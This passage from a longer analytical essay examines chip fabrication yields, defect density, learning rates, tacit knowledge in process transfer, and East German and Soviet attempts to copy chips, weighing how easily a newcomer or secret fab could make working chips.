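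They are also poor evidence that a dirty process can make AI chips. Each 910C die measures about 665 mm², according to Epoch AI. Under the Poisson model, a 20 per cent yield at that size implies roughly 0.24 defects per cm². This estimate is rough because it ignores systematic loss and any chips the maker rescued by switching off faulty parts. But it suggests that even a fairly clean fab can have a very low yield on large dies.

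### Smaller dies and spare parts

A fab with an imperfect process can build a large processor from smaller dies. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, while the 910C had two of about 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason, because the 950 relies much more on SMIC. At an assumed 0.5 defects per cm², the smaller dies would raise the Poisson yield from under 4 per cent to almost 14 per cent. If defects cluster, the yield would rise from 14 to 25 per cent.

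Splitting a chip into several dies helps because the fab can test the dies first and package only good ones together. However, the packaging is more complicated, and if it fails, the good dies inside are wasted. The processor may also lose some performance because signals have to travel between the dies.

Another way is to design the chip to survive defects. Memory is the easiest case, because it consists of the same small cell repeated many times. Designers add spare cells, which the chip switches in to replace cells that fail testing. Boning notes that this stops working if there are too many faults or if a defect hits the switching circuits.

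Processors with many identical cores, the units that do the calculations, can use the same method. An H100 has 144 cores, but Nvidia sells it with 132 active, so up to 12 can be faulty. Cerebras puts TSMC's defect density for this generation at about 0.1 per cm², or about 59 defects across the 72 dies on a wafer. Under the Poisson model, only 44 per cent of the dies would be free of defects, but the spare cores make many of the others saleable too.

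Cerebras says that parts other than cores may take up as much as half of such a chip. A rough estimate can assume that any defect in that half is fatal, while the other half can lose 12 cores. For an 8 cm² die at one defect per cm², tolerating those losses raises the Poisson yield from 0.03 per cent to about 1.8 per cent, or from one good chip in 41 wafers to more than one per wafer. At five defects per cm² the yield is still practically zero, because the unprotected half has an average of 20 defects.

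Cerebras has taken the idea much further. Its chip covers 462 cm² and would have about 46 defects at TSMC's density, so essentially none would work without spares. But it has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are active, and the connections between them can route signals around a defective one. Each defect disables about 0.05 mm² of silicon, compared with roughly 6 mm² on an H100. Cerebras is promoting its own product, but the chip is on sale, which is good evidence that the method works on a process with few defects.

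Clustering improves the yield of an ordinary chip but can be harmful here, because a tight group of defects may outnumber the spares in one area, according to the Cerebras article. Designers also have to plan for spares from the start, so someone who copied a chip design without them could not add them in the fab. But an owner who doesn't have to sell a uniform product could use processors with 100 working cores, or 80, that Nvidia would have to throw away or sell as a lesser model.

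### Losses that remain on the smallest chip

In 2002 and 2003, Leachman and C. Neil Berglund surveyed yield losses at five companies' fabs in Asia, Europe and the United States for International Sematech, an industry research consortium. To separate random losses from systematic ones, which follow a pattern over time or across the wafer, they overlaid the test results of many wafers and found the position where dies worked most often. They assumed that this position had escaped the systematic problems, then corrected for luck, since the best of several hundred positions will do a little better than average by chance. In one example with 755 wafers, the average yield was 43 per cent and the best position reached 57 per cent. Leachman estimated that random defects alone would have allowed 52 per cent, and that systematic problems cut this by about a sixth.

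The survey's results for 11 products include these six. D0 covers only the random background, so bursts of contamination count as systematic.

| Company | Node | Die area (cm²) | Overall yield | Yield with systematic loss only | Yield with random loss only | D0 (per cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 nm | 0.75 | 57% | 70% | 82% | 0.27 |
| B | 130 nm | 0.65 | 43% | 83% | 52% | 1.01 |
| D | 220 nm | 0.56 | 76% | 85% | 90% | 0.19 |
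| D | 180 nm | 0.288 | 36% | 55% | 66% | 1.44 |
| E | 180 nm | 0.66 | 82% | 88% | 93% | 0.12 |
| E | 350 nm | 0.673 | 94% | 98% | 96% | 0.06 |

The two 180 nm processes differ twelvefold in defect density, although both belonged to established chipmakers. Company E's dies were more than twice as large as company D's, yet more than twice as many of them worked. Company D did much better at 220 nm, so its trouble was specific to the 180 nm process. Leachman does not give the age of each process, and company D's 180 nm line may have been newer.

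Applied to other products, the formula implies that about a third of 8 cm² dies would work with company E's figures. With company D's figures, practically none would, but about half of 0.05 cm² controllers would. The one-third estimate is probably too high, because losses at the wafer's edge get worse as dies get larger.

Random defects would kill only about 7 per cent of company D's imaginary controllers because the dies are so small, but systematic problems would still kill 45 per cent. Systematic loss exceeded random loss in eight of the 11 products in the survey. Leachman suspects that fabs underestimate systematic loss because particles are easier to find and confirm than other causes. One surveyed company said that "we work on the problems that we can see".

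Edge loss was the most common systematic problem at all five companies. Leachman calls it a difficult process integration problem because fixing it means adjusting patterning, etching, deposition and polishing together. Other systematic losses occurred when patterns went missing because the wafer was not level under the lens, or when whole films lifted off after too harsh a cleaning. Seemingly harmless changes to the water supply or a solvent had also made yields crash.

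These experienced fabs had already got most of their process right. A newcomer's systematic losses could be total. A film that is too thick for the next etch may spoil every die. If the transistors' threshold, the voltage at which they switch on, is far from what the designers assumed, no chip on the wafer will work, even a small one. Ys is then zero, which makes the yield zero. Spare circuits don't help, because the fab makes them with the same faulty step.

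Choosing a small chip therefore removes much less of the knowledge barrier than the first table suggests. It mostly reduces the need for cleanliness, which a builder can partly buy through air filters, sealed wafer carriers and modern machines. The builder still has to get several hundred steps to work together, where inexperience is likely to hurt most. However, Leachman thinks systematic faults are usually quicker to fix than random ones because their patterns offer clues to the cause, which would help a newcomer.

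### Chips that pass the test and fail later

The yield at the final test also doesn't account for chips that fail later in use. A particle may narrow a wire without breaking it, so the chip passes. Over the following months, the current pushes metal atoms away from the narrow spot until the wire breaks. Boning therefore treats low yield in the fab as a warning of later failures. Some chips that are already faulty also pass because the tests are imperfect.

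*Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* provides evidence from burn-in data on 77,000 IBM microprocessors. During burn-in, a manufacturer runs new chips under stress to make the weak ones fail early. Among dies that had passed their first test, those with many faulty neighbours on the wafer failed during burn-in more often than those from good regions.

A fab can limit the harm from breakdowns by discarding good dies that have bad neighbours, or by keeping them for less important jobs. But a dirty process has many bad regions, so its owner would have to throw away a larger share of the chips that passed or put up with more breakdowns. Breakdowns are tolerable in a data centre, where staff can replace a failed processor. They are a bigger problem for a cheap controller inside a machine that is hard to reach, but that is the kind of chip a dirty fab is best able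 to make.

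## Why does a new process take months or years to work well?

A fab improves its process through learning cycles, each of which takes at least as long as a wafer needs to pass through the factory. If that takes six weeks, and the engineers need another two to test the wafers and trace the fault, they can complete six or seven cycles in a year. They can run several experiments at once, but an experiment that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it.

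### One round of the learning cycle

All five companies in the survey by Leachman and Berglund traced defects in much the same way. At several points in the process, optical scanners inspect a few wafers from some of the batches, which are called lots. They scan the same wafers each time, so engineers can ignore the older defects and see which group of steps added the new ones. Later, the engineers compare the positions of these defects with those of the failed chips to work out how often each kind of defect makes a chip fail.

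The fab prints test patterns in the narrow strips between dies, where the saw will later cut. Engineers measure the patterns electrically soon after the first layer of metal wiring goes on, and again at the end of fabrication. The early measurement can reveal badly formed transistors weeks before there is a finished chip to test.

After the final test, engineers plot the results on a map of the wafer. The shape of the dead area is often a good clue to the cause. Concentric rings can come from gas escaping from a film or from badly calibrated equipment, and "fingers" of dead dies can mean that a film is lifting off. A checkerboard pattern may point to lithography, which exposes the wafer one rectangle at a time. Whole rows of dead dies may mean only that the tester is faulty and the chips are fine.

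To find the cause, engineers look for something the bad wafers have in common, such as one chamber of one machine, a long wait between two steps or the time since the last maintenance. They may cut open a failed chip to look for physical evidence. Then they change a recipe, often on only half of a lot so they can compare it with the other half, and the cycle starts again.

The better fabs also kept a running record of how many dies they lost to each cause. In Leachman's example, problems at the wafer's edge ruined 6 per cent of the dies, bursts of particles ruined 7 per cent, and all known causes together ruined 44 per cent. If a fab loses more dies than the known causes account for, its engineers know they have missed a cause.

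### Why faults hide one another and steps fail together

Large faults make smaller ones hard to detect. Suppose one fault kills 95 per cent of the dies and another, independent fault kills 30 per cent, so the yield is 3.5 per cent. Fixing only the smaller fault raises the yield to 5 per cent. Ordinary variation between lots could produce a change that small, so the engineers may conclude that the fix did nothing. If they fix the larger fault first, the yield rises to 70 per cent, and the smaller fault causes all the remaining losses.

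Some faults don't show up until others are fixed. If the transistors don't switch, the final test can't reveal whether the wiring above them is sound. In the surveyed fabs, transistor problems dominated during development and early production, followed later by wiring problems, although Leachman notes that the wiring problems had been there from the start. A fab can check the wiring earlier by running only the wiring steps on blank wafers, but this leaves out any effect the transistor steps would have had on the surface underneath.

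Steps that work alone can also fail in combination. Engineers usually develop a process in groups of related steps called modules, such as etching. They adjust each module until it gives the same result every time, then join the modules into a full process. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996), a study of how chipmakers do this, found that even modules already in use often gave unexpected results when combined with new ones.

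Part of the difficulty is that so many pairs of steps could interact. Ten steps form 45 pairs, while 300 steps form almost 45,000. Most pairs don't interact, but nobody knows in advance which ones do. Leachman therefore advises companies to spread out their changes. One surveyed company switched its wiring from tungsten to copper in an intermediate process between the 250 nm and 180 nm generations, to avoid introducing a new metal and smaller dimensions at the same time.

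Appleyard and colleagues describe a memory maker, which they call Supreme Technologies, that developed a process in which about 90 per cent of the steps were new, compared with a more typical 50 to 55 per cent. The company expected to have the process running in its development fab after two years, but it took three, and almost the whole core team was replaced halfway through. The development fab was small and had only one each of some critical machines, so experiments had to queue. The project eventually succeeded.

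Every step is new to a newcomer's team, even if other companies have used it for decades, so the newcomer's position is closer to Supreme's than to that of a company making a routine upgrade. But unlike Supreme, a newcomer can choose steps that other fabs have already made to work together.

### How long it took established fabs

Leachman and Berglund measured how quickly the surveyed companies improved their yield at three nodes. To compare different products, they estimated the yield each process would have had on a 0.5 cm² die. They then recorded the time from the first wafer until yield loss, the share of dies that fail, fell to certain levels.

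| Node | First wafer | Months to 50% loss | Months to 40% loss | Months to 20% loss | Average monthly cut in yield loss | Slowest and fastest monthly cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | November 1995 | 16 | 17 | 55 | 4.4% | 1.5% and 7.7% |
| 250 nm | April 1997 | 22 | 24 | 61 | 4.0% | 2.0% and 4.8% |
| 180 nm | May 1999 | 24 | 31 | 36 | 6.5% | 2.1% and 12.0% |

The monthly cut is a percentage of the remaining loss. At the average rate, a 350 nm process that was losing 50 per cent of its dies would be losing about 48 per cent after a month. The average rates would halve the loss in about 15 months at 350 nm, 17 months at 250 nm and 10 months at 180 nm. But rates varied widely between companies, even though all of them knew how to make chips. At 180 nm, the fastest recorded improvement would halve the loss in under six months, while the slowest would take almost three years.

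Each time in the table runs from when the first of the five companies ran wafers at the node to when the first of them reached the milestone, so the times don't describe any single company. The data also end in about 2002. The companies were developing these processes for the first time, on machines that were new to them. Someone starting at 180 nm today could use an established process and machines that behave more consistently, but would lack the companies' experience. The table is therefore a better guide to how slowly faults come to light than to how long a newcomer would take.

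Choosing an older node does help. Leachman combined the survey with earlier data from the University of California, Berkeley, and found that yields at the start of production were much lower at 180 nm than at 500 nm. Engineers learned faster at 180 nm, but not by enough to make up for the lower starting yields.

Early yields can be very low even at an experienced company. Appleyard and colleagues compared eight processes for the same generation of memory chip, assuming that each wafer cost $1,000 to process. A die would have cost about $15 if every one had worked. In one process, the early yield was so low that each good die cost about $1,466 more than in the best of the eight, which implies that only around one die in a hundred worked. Fabs that began with many defects found it hard to catch up, especially at the newest nodes. Appleyard and colleagues explain that know-how spreads through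 engineers changing jobs and articles in technical journals, which takes time, so it has spread further at older nodes.

Comparable figures for today's nodes are hard to find, because chipmakers guard them. According to the industry site SemiWiki, Samsung has fixed its yield problems at 5 and 4 nm. It introduced those processes at the start of the decade, so the problems may have lasted for years. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C was close to 40 per cent, up from 20 per cent about a year earlier. That would mean yield loss fell by roughly 2.4 per cent a month, slower than the average at any node in the survey. But it is unclear how many of those dies came from a Chinese fab. The best recent evidence comes from TSMC's plant in Arizona, which uses a process that had already matured elsewhere.

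### What a learning rate means

Economists rarely have access to yield data, so they mostly infer learning from prices. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994) found an average learning rate of 20 per cent for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. This means that the cost of making one more chip falls by 20 per cent each time a company doubles the total number it has made. If a chip costs $100 when a company has made 10,000 of them, it will cost $80 at 20,000, $64 at 40,000, and about $11 after ten doublings, at about ten million. At a steady rate of production, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

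Irwin and Klenow also found that companies learn from one another, though a company learned three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from a rival making one.

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated a similar rate of 22 per cent, with a range of 16 to 28 per cent, for processors and other non-memory chips. They used about 17,000 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which chip designers reported what they had paid contract manufacturers for wafers. A manufacturer learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made abroad with the same technology. However, the rest of the world usually makes so many more wafers that the manufacturer may learn more from them in total. When Goldberg and colleagues assumed that manufacturers learned only from their own output of the same technology,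 the estimated rate fell to 4.5 per cent.

Suppose a new fab has made its first 1,000 wafers using a process that other countries have used to make 10 million. In the model, each foreign wafer adds about a seventh as much experience as one of the fab's own, so the fab has the equivalent of 1.4 million wafers' experience. If it couldn't learn from anyone else, it would have the experience of only 1,000 wafers, which is more than ten doublings behind, and its costs would be roughly 14 times as high. Nobody has tested the model on a case this extreme, so the result is at best a rough indication of what isolation might cost.

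A secret fab would be partly cut off from this learning. Goldberg and colleagues say the likely channels include foreign investment, licences, joint research, recruitment, and contact with customers and equipment suppliers. Companies can close most of these channels to a country they don't want to help. The study found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. But some of what the model treats as learning is improvement in the machines, which a secret fab would get if it managed to buy the machines.

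The estimate of learning across borders is less secure than the overall rate because it rests mainly on the prices that latecomers charged. Chinese manufacturers, for example, entered the market for 90 nm chips at lower prices than the Taiwanese and Japanese manufacturers already there. Goldberg and colleagues allow for differences in wages, but they can't rule out that China subsidised early production. They consider learning a better explanation because latecomers from several other countries also entered at lower prices.

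In the same survey, customers reported what share of the wafers they ordered between 2005 and 2008 met their specification. The share was above 75 per cent, the top band, for all orders from China, 89 per cent of orders from Taiwan and 78 per cent of orders from the United States. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that this was because China mostly made older types of chip. The share of acceptable wafers is a looser measure than die yield, but the result suggests that a country behind the frontier can run an established process well.

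Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, concluded that yields improve because engineers deliberately work on them, rather than as a by-product of making more wafers. In earlier work that Appleyard and colleagues summarise, they found that companies could speed up the improvement by assigning more engineers to experiments. In a commercial fab, this takes engineers away from other processes and uses machines that could be making products. A government fab with a single process and no customers could devote most of its early wafers to experiments, and it might then learn more from each wafer than commercial learning rates suggest.

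### What a process loses when it moves

A fab's documents don't contain all the knowledge needed to run its process, so a company can't move the process to another plant just by sending the files. Such moves are difficult even when the company owns both plants and employs all the experts. Appleyard and colleagues wrote that engineers developed many process steps from "art and know-how rather than science". The engineers could not predict from theory how a step would behave, so they had to experiment, and the resulting recipe did not necessarily work on a different machine.

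Hatch and Mowery studied what happened when companies moved new processes from development plants to mass-production plants. Some of what engineers had learned applied only at the development plant, so the company in effect lost it in the move. The production plants did better if the company had a plant dedicated to development, and if that plant was nearby and had the same equipment.

Intel took the idea of identical equipment furthest with a policy called Copy Exactly. A plant that receives a process reproduces the original plant in as much detail as it can, down to the lengths of the pipes and the positions of the machines. In a talk recorded in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), David Mowery called this a remarkable example of "pre-scientific problem solving". Intel's engineers didn't understand the process fully enough to copy only the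 details that mattered, so copying everything was safer.

Leachman found plenty of evidence for the policy. The surveyed companies had lost yield because the two plants used different models of machine, calibrated them differently or bought different solvents. Even machines of the same type were not interchangeable. Four of the five companies started running all the critical layers of a wafer through the same lithography machine, because yields rose enough to justify the lost flexibility. Many kinds of failure became a little rarer, but the companies couldn't identify a specific fault that the change had fixed. Replacing one mask with another could also change the yield, even though both met the specification.

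Appleyard and colleagues describe a second company, which they call Multiplex Electronics, that had a policy much like Intel's. Multiplex took about six years to put the policy fully into practice. It expected the receiving plant to come within 1 per cent of the original plant's latest yield. The two plants each did part of the processing on more than 200 test wafers to check that their results matched. A large binder held all the specifications, along with descriptions of typical failures.

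Multiplex also sent engineers and technicians from the receiving plant to work at the original one for six months to a year. According to Appleyard and colleagues, the binder was not enough because documents often cover a single step and give the recipe that worked, but leave out the experiments that failed. Those may survive only in one engineer's notebook or memory, and someone who doesn't know about them may repeat them. Much of this knowledge could be recorded but isn't, so a company that kept better notes could pass on more of it in writing.

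### What happened in Arizona

TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build fabs in Arizona, and the project soon fell behind schedule. In October 2023 John Naughton argued in the Guardian that much of the trouble had to do with tacit knowledge, and compared the case to that of the laser Collins had studied. DevelopSense's *Tacit Knowledge Transfer Makes the News* quotes Naughton's remark that such knowledge is never written down, "and you won't find it in ChatGPT, either".

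The yields that followed were better than this argument would suggest. In April 2024, the first Arizona fab began running 4 nm engineering wafers, which test a process before commercial production. *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan's in win for U.S. push* (Hawkins, 2024) reports that the head of TSMC's American division told a webinar that October that the share of usable chips was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. The figure came from a webinar participant, and TSMC declined to comment on it directly. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* says only that yields have been comparable to those in Taiwan, with volume production under way since late 2024. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026.

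The delays came mostly before the process started. Hawkins reports that TSMC delayed full production from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled people to install the machines and had problems with safety and management. Installing the machines takes practical skill too, so Naughton was partly right. But once the machines were running, the process seems to have reached the standard of the Taiwanese plants in about six months.

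TSMC now expects to repeat this at 3 nm. Its second Arizona fab is due to receive its machines in the last quarter of 2026, according to Chen, and *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that TSMC has brought mass production forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027. That would leave roughly a year to install the machines and get the process working. TrendForce reports that TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, also began volume production in late 2024 with what the company called a good yield.

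TSMC's first American venture, WaferTech, went less smoothly. According to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*, it took four years to stabilise, and its profit margins on identical products stayed 20 to 25 per cent below those in Taiwan. These figures concern costs rather than yields, so the process itself may have worked well while the rest of the business did not.

TSMC's success in Arizona is strong evidence that an advanced process can work well far from where engineers developed it, but much weaker evidence that outsiders could get one working. TSMC owned a process that already worked in Taiwan, had engineers who knew it, and could call on its usual equipment makers, whose tools it had announced for the site in 2022. A secret fab might have none of these advantages. Because TSMC had all of them in Arizona, its success there doesn't show which it could have done without.

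### Could measurement recover what is lost?

The losses Hatch and Mowery found might be losses of tacit knowledge, which a newcomer would need to get from experienced people. They might instead be losses of facts about particular machines, which anyone with suitable instruments and enough wafers can find.

The benefit of identical equipment supports the explanation based on machines. If companies mainly lost skill when they moved a process, buying the same machines for both plants should have helped less. This evidence isn't conclusive, because engineers also develop a feel for the machines they know, which may be less useful on others. Intel's Copy Exactly is clearer evidence for the same explanation. If nobody at Intel knew whether the length of a pipe mattered, no expert could have explained it to the receiving plant. The information was in the layout of the building, and engineers could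 have discovered the pipe's effect by measurement, for instance by checking whether gas from a longer pipe reached the chamber late.

Multiplex's staff exchanges suggest that tacit knowledge matters, since a company would hardly send people away for up to a year if documents and measurements were enough. But Appleyard and colleagues mention other benefits of the exchanges. Production staff accept a new process more readily if they have helped to shape it, and they get practice in raising output before they have to do it at their own plant. The advantage of having the two plants close together is equally ambiguous evidence, because it may come from working side by side or from solving problems sooner.

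Differences between machines probably explain much of what companies lost. But this is not good evidence that a newcomer needs little tacit knowledge. Every company in these studies had experienced engineers at both ends of the move, so a shortage of skill could hardly show up in the data. Appleyard and colleagues write that hiring another company's best process engineers may be necessary for copying its process but is not sufficient, because some of the skill lies in how the organisation works together.

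Measurement can replace some experience, but it takes time and uses up wafers. Suppose a fault has 20 equally likely causes and a full learning cycle takes eight weeks. A beginner who tests one cause per cycle will need 84 weeks on average to find the right one, while an expert who can narrow the list to three will need 16. If the fab divides each lot into five groups and tests five causes at once, the beginner's average drops to 20 weeks and the expert's to eight, which cuts the expert's lead from 68 weeks to 12.

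This works only if the true cause is on the beginner's list. The groups that failed to build Collins's laser could have kept varying the electrodes and the gas without success, because it had not occurred to them that the wire was too long. Experienced fabs have the same trouble. Leachman suspected that they were losing a growing share of chips to variations within each die, which their engineers rarely found because the fabs took too few measurements.

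## Can published papers, patents and copied designs replace experience?

If a fab can't hire people who have run a similar process, its beginners will get most of their list of possible causes from documents. A great deal has been published about chipmaking, but it covers some kinds of knowledge much better than others.

### What a reader can find

| Source | What it usually contains | What is usually missing |
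|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | The physics of each step, equations, typical ranges | Settings for a particular machine |
| Research papers | New materials and structures, results from good wafers | Failed attempts, how often the result came out well |
| Patents | Structures, materials, wide ranges of settings | The settings the fab really uses |
| Design kits | Layout rules, electrical behaviour of the transistors | How the fab achieves that behaviour |
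| Teardown reports | Dimensions and materials of a finished chip | Temporary films, temperatures, times |
| University process documents | Whole process flows for one laboratory | Evidence of good yields on large, complex chips |

Patents give newcomers limited help. An inventor has to describe the invention well enough for a person skilled in the field to reproduce it, so the description assumes experience that newcomers lack. Inventors also claim wide ranges to stop rivals from getting around the patent with a small change. A patent might cover every temperature from 300 to 600 degrees when only a narrow band in the middle gives a decent yield.

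Companies that publish teardown reports cut chips open and photograph the layers under an electron microscope. The photographs can't show how hot the furnace was, or a protective film that the fab laid down and later removed. Design kits, the files that a chipmaker gives to customers who design chips, also leave out manufacturing details. In 2020 Google and the American chipmaker SkyWater published the kit for a 130 nm process. Anyone can now design a chip that SkyWater could make, but the kit doesn't include SkyWater's instructions for making it.

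University documents come closest to what a newcomer needs. For example, the University of California, Berkeley has published reports on a complete 350 nm process that it ran in its own laboratory.

Exact production recipes mostly stay private, as do the reasons behind them, the failed attempts and the corrections for individual machines. Journals rarely publish failures, and companies guard their full process flows closely. South Korean prosecutors, for example, have pursued a case over handwritten notes on Samsung's process flow. An AI model trained only on public documents would have the same gaps.

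### One step, with an unusually good theory

Thermal oxidation is among the chipmaking steps where published literature comes closest to replacing experience. A furnace heats the silicon wafer in oxygen or steam, which turns its surface into glass, an insulator. In older kinds of transistor, a thin layer of this glass separates the silicon from the gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off.

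In 1965 Bruce Deal and Andrew Grove, who worked at the American chipmaker Fairchild, published an equation for how thick the glass grows:

x² + A·x = B·(t + τ)

x is the thickness and t is the time in the furnace. A and B depend on the temperature and the gas, and τ accounts for any glass already on the wafer. Oxygen has to pass through the existing glass to reach fresh silicon, so growth slows as the film thickens. Textbooks print values for A and B, so a reader can calculate a reasonable first setting for a given thickness without processing a wafer.

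The reader would still have to find out how hot the wafers really get. Near common furnace temperatures, one degree changes the growth rate by roughly 1 per cent, and one end of a furnace may be several degrees hotter than the other. A trace of water in supposedly dry oxygen also speeds up growth. A film of the right thickness can still be useless if contamination has left electric charge in it and shifted the threshold voltage. Early makers of this kind of transistor struggled for years with sodium, which is in sweat and many ordinary chemicals. Textbooks now warn about sodium, so a beginner would know to suspect it, but only experiments can show which bottle, pipe or glove it comes from in a particular fab.

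This step also shows why older processes are easier to learn from books. The equation works well for thick films but underestimates how fast films thinner than about 30 nm grow in dry oxygen. Around 1970, when the smallest features on a chip were about 10 micrometres (10,000 nm) wide, the glass under the gate was about 100 nm thick. At the 180 nm node it is 3 or 4 nm. A one-nanometre error is therefore about 1 per cent of the older film's thickness but at least a quarter of the newer one's. Leachman also found that newer nodes started production at lower yields, which supports the same conclusion.

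### What a buyer gets along with the machine

Equipment makers now supply much of the knowledge that a fab's own engineers used to hold. They develop recipes for common films and etches on their own test wafers and provide one to the buyer as a starting point. That recipe is the result of many experiments, most of which the buyer never sees.

Automatic control also replaces some skill. In run-to-run control, an instrument measures the wafers after each lot, and software adjusts the machine before the next. If the first lot's film is 10 nm too thick and the software corrects 30 per cent of the error each time, the second lot is 7 nm too thick, the third 4.9 nm, and the eighth less than 1 nm. Correcting only part of the error avoids overcorrecting for random variation. This works even if nobody knows why the film was too thick, but somebody still has to choose the right thickness, and the software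 can't correct a property that no instrument measures.

Equipment makers send engineers to install and repair their machines. These engineers have often seen a machine's faults before at other fabs, but they mostly help with that machine. A supplier's etch recipe may work on a clean test wafer but fail on one that carries residue from the buyer's previous step, so the buyer still has to do most of the process integration. A buyer who buys the machine second-hand or through a front company may get no visits from these engineers.

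### Copying simple chips in Dresden

East Germany tried to build a chip industry largely from documents and samples, with few experienced people and little outside help. *Werner Hartmann und der Aufbau der Mikroelektronikindustrie in der DDR* (Augustine, 2003) follows the early years through the career of Hartmann, the physicist who set up the state's microelectronics institute in Dresden in 1961. Its main source is Hartmann's memoirs, which he wrote in the 1980s partly to make sense of his sudden dismissal in 1974. Hartmann had reason to blame the ministers, but Augustine could compare the memoirs with letters and official files.

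The published literature lacked some very important technical figures that Hartmann's team needed to plan a pilot line, and the authorities cancelled trips to American and Japanese companies in 1965 and 1966. Hartmann then asked to buy a ready-made plan, but the Soviet Union had none to offer and the United States banned such sales. Two Soviet planners came to help, but they had no experience in the field. Finally, the Soviet electronics minister answered Hartmann's questions about yields during a visit to Dresden, which allowed the team to decide how big the line should be. It opened in April 1968. Expected yields are easy to write down, so they aren't tacit knowledge, but the people who knew them hadn't published them.

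Stolen documents did not help much. Hartmann received photocopied production instructions that evidently came from American companies, but thought the institute gained nothing from them. Most contained little that American journals hadn't already published, and others called for American materials that the institute couldn't get. Hartmann wrote that spending the same money on sending a few specialists abroad would have been worth many times more. Security rules also made the documents nearly useless, because only Hartmann and the relevant department heads could read them, and the department heads were not allowed to discuss them with each other or with their staff.

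Samples were more useful. In June 1967 the minister in charge of electronics gave the institute a box of Texas Instruments logic circuits and told it to copy them. The following spring the institute had a working logic gate with seven transistors and a yield of 16 per cent, and that September a circuit with 14 transistors reached 30 per cent. These yields were poor for such simple circuits, but Augustine reports that the copies performed very well and takes this as proof that the institute had mastered the process. By 1973 it was making 250,000 to 300,000 circuits a year in one series alone. That November it finished a laboratory version of a Texas Instruments calculator chip with about 4,000 transistors, which a factory in Erfurt began producing in 1974.

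A team that started with physicists rather than chipmakers learned to copy simple chips. It learned some things from people, including on a 1964 trip to West Germany that Augustine considers essential to building its dust-free rooms. But it had no equipment maker to provide a starting recipe. By 1974 the institute had developed, alone or with partners, nearly every machine used to make chips in East Germany. It even cut its own wafers, because the state supplier couldn't process silicon cleanly enough.

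The early delay was due more to a shortage of resources than to a lack of knowledge. The institute opened in October 1961 but didn't start developing circuits until 1966. In between, Hartmann struggled to get money, buildings and staff, and builders kept leaving for higher-priority projects. Once development began, the first circuit took less than two years.

### The one-megabit memory chip

In 1977 the East German leadership learned that the country was up to nine years behind the leading countries in microelectronics, according to Marotz (2014), in *On the way to world class*. It responded with industrial espionage and a huge research programme. The ruling party put the cost of its microelectronics effort at 14 billion marks, according to Buthmann (1997), in *Kadersicherung im Kombinat VEB Carl Zeiss Jena*. The best-known product was a memory chip that stored one megabit, about a million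 binary digits. The Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C* dates the order to 1986, and on 12 September 1988 the developers presented a working sample to the country's leader, Erich Honecker.

It is unclear how closely the East German chip copied a Japanese design. Park (2019), in *Made in GDR*, treats the claim that it was a copy as a rumour, but reports that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had obtained documents from Toshiba. The programme also depended on Western equipment.

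An internal party paper from 1989, which Buthmann reproduces, compares three generations of memory chip with progress abroad.

| Memory chip | First research sample | Laboratory production | Mass production | Mass production abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 kilobit | 1981 | 1986 | 1988 | 1979–80 |
| 256 kilobit | 1987 | 1988 | planned for 1990 | 1983 |
| 1 megabit | 1988 | 1989 | planned for 1992 | 1986–87 |

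East Germany's first samples of the 64-kilobit and one-megabit chips appeared within about two years of mass production abroad. But the 64-kilobit chip took another seven years to reach mass production in East Germany, and neither of the other two chips reached it before German reunification in 1990. Documents and copied designs seem to have helped much more with making a sample, which takes only one good die from any number of wafers, than with developing a mass-production process that works week after week.

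The Dresden plant made about 35,000 of the megabit chips in 1988 and 1989. Marotz estimates that each cost about 100 times as much as Toshiba's, which had been in mass production for two years. The yield of the 256-kilobit chip was only 6.1 per cent, and an industrial accident in July 1989 reduced it to below 1 per cent.

This was a commercial disaster, but a government that needed a few thousand chips for military equipment might have been satisfied with 35,000 at any price. The output was tiny for large-scale computing. Together, the chips would have held about 4.6 gigabytes, less than the working memory of an ordinary modern phone.

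According to Buthmann, the West German company Siemens used a licence from Toshiba to reach the megabit generation in 1988, about two years after Toshiba did. Since even an experienced company with the original maker's cooperation took time to catch up, some of East Germany's delay would have happened to almost anyone starting from behind.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had far more access to machines. The CIA reported that in the late 1970s alone the Soviets acquired thousands of pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, worth hundreds of millions of dollars and covering every major stage of production. Zelenograd, the Soviet equivalent of Silicon Valley, was "equipped, literally from scratch, with Western technology". The CIA thought this had given the Soviet Union a modern microelectronics industry. American officials were trying to tighten export controls at the time, and the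 National Academies warned that the evidence on Soviet acquisitions was fragmentary.

The Soviet Union still gained less than it might have from the technology it took. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) attributes this to a sluggish economy and a lack of business contacts with the West, which left it less able than today's China to use that technology. Missing contacts would have meant missing know-how, but the sluggish economy was a separate problem, and so was the small market for Soviet chips. Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* points out that Zelenograd's main customer was always the Soviet military. American chipmakers sold to the whole world. A small market also slows learning if making more wafers gives engineers more chances to improve a process, but it would have held the industry back even if its engineers had known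 everything.

East Germany and the Soviet Union did not pool what they learned. While engineers in Dresden were copying Texas Instruments circuits, a Soviet team was separately copying the same family. Augustine writes that the Soviet government was unwilling to share technology with military uses.

### How much of the failure was missing knowledge?

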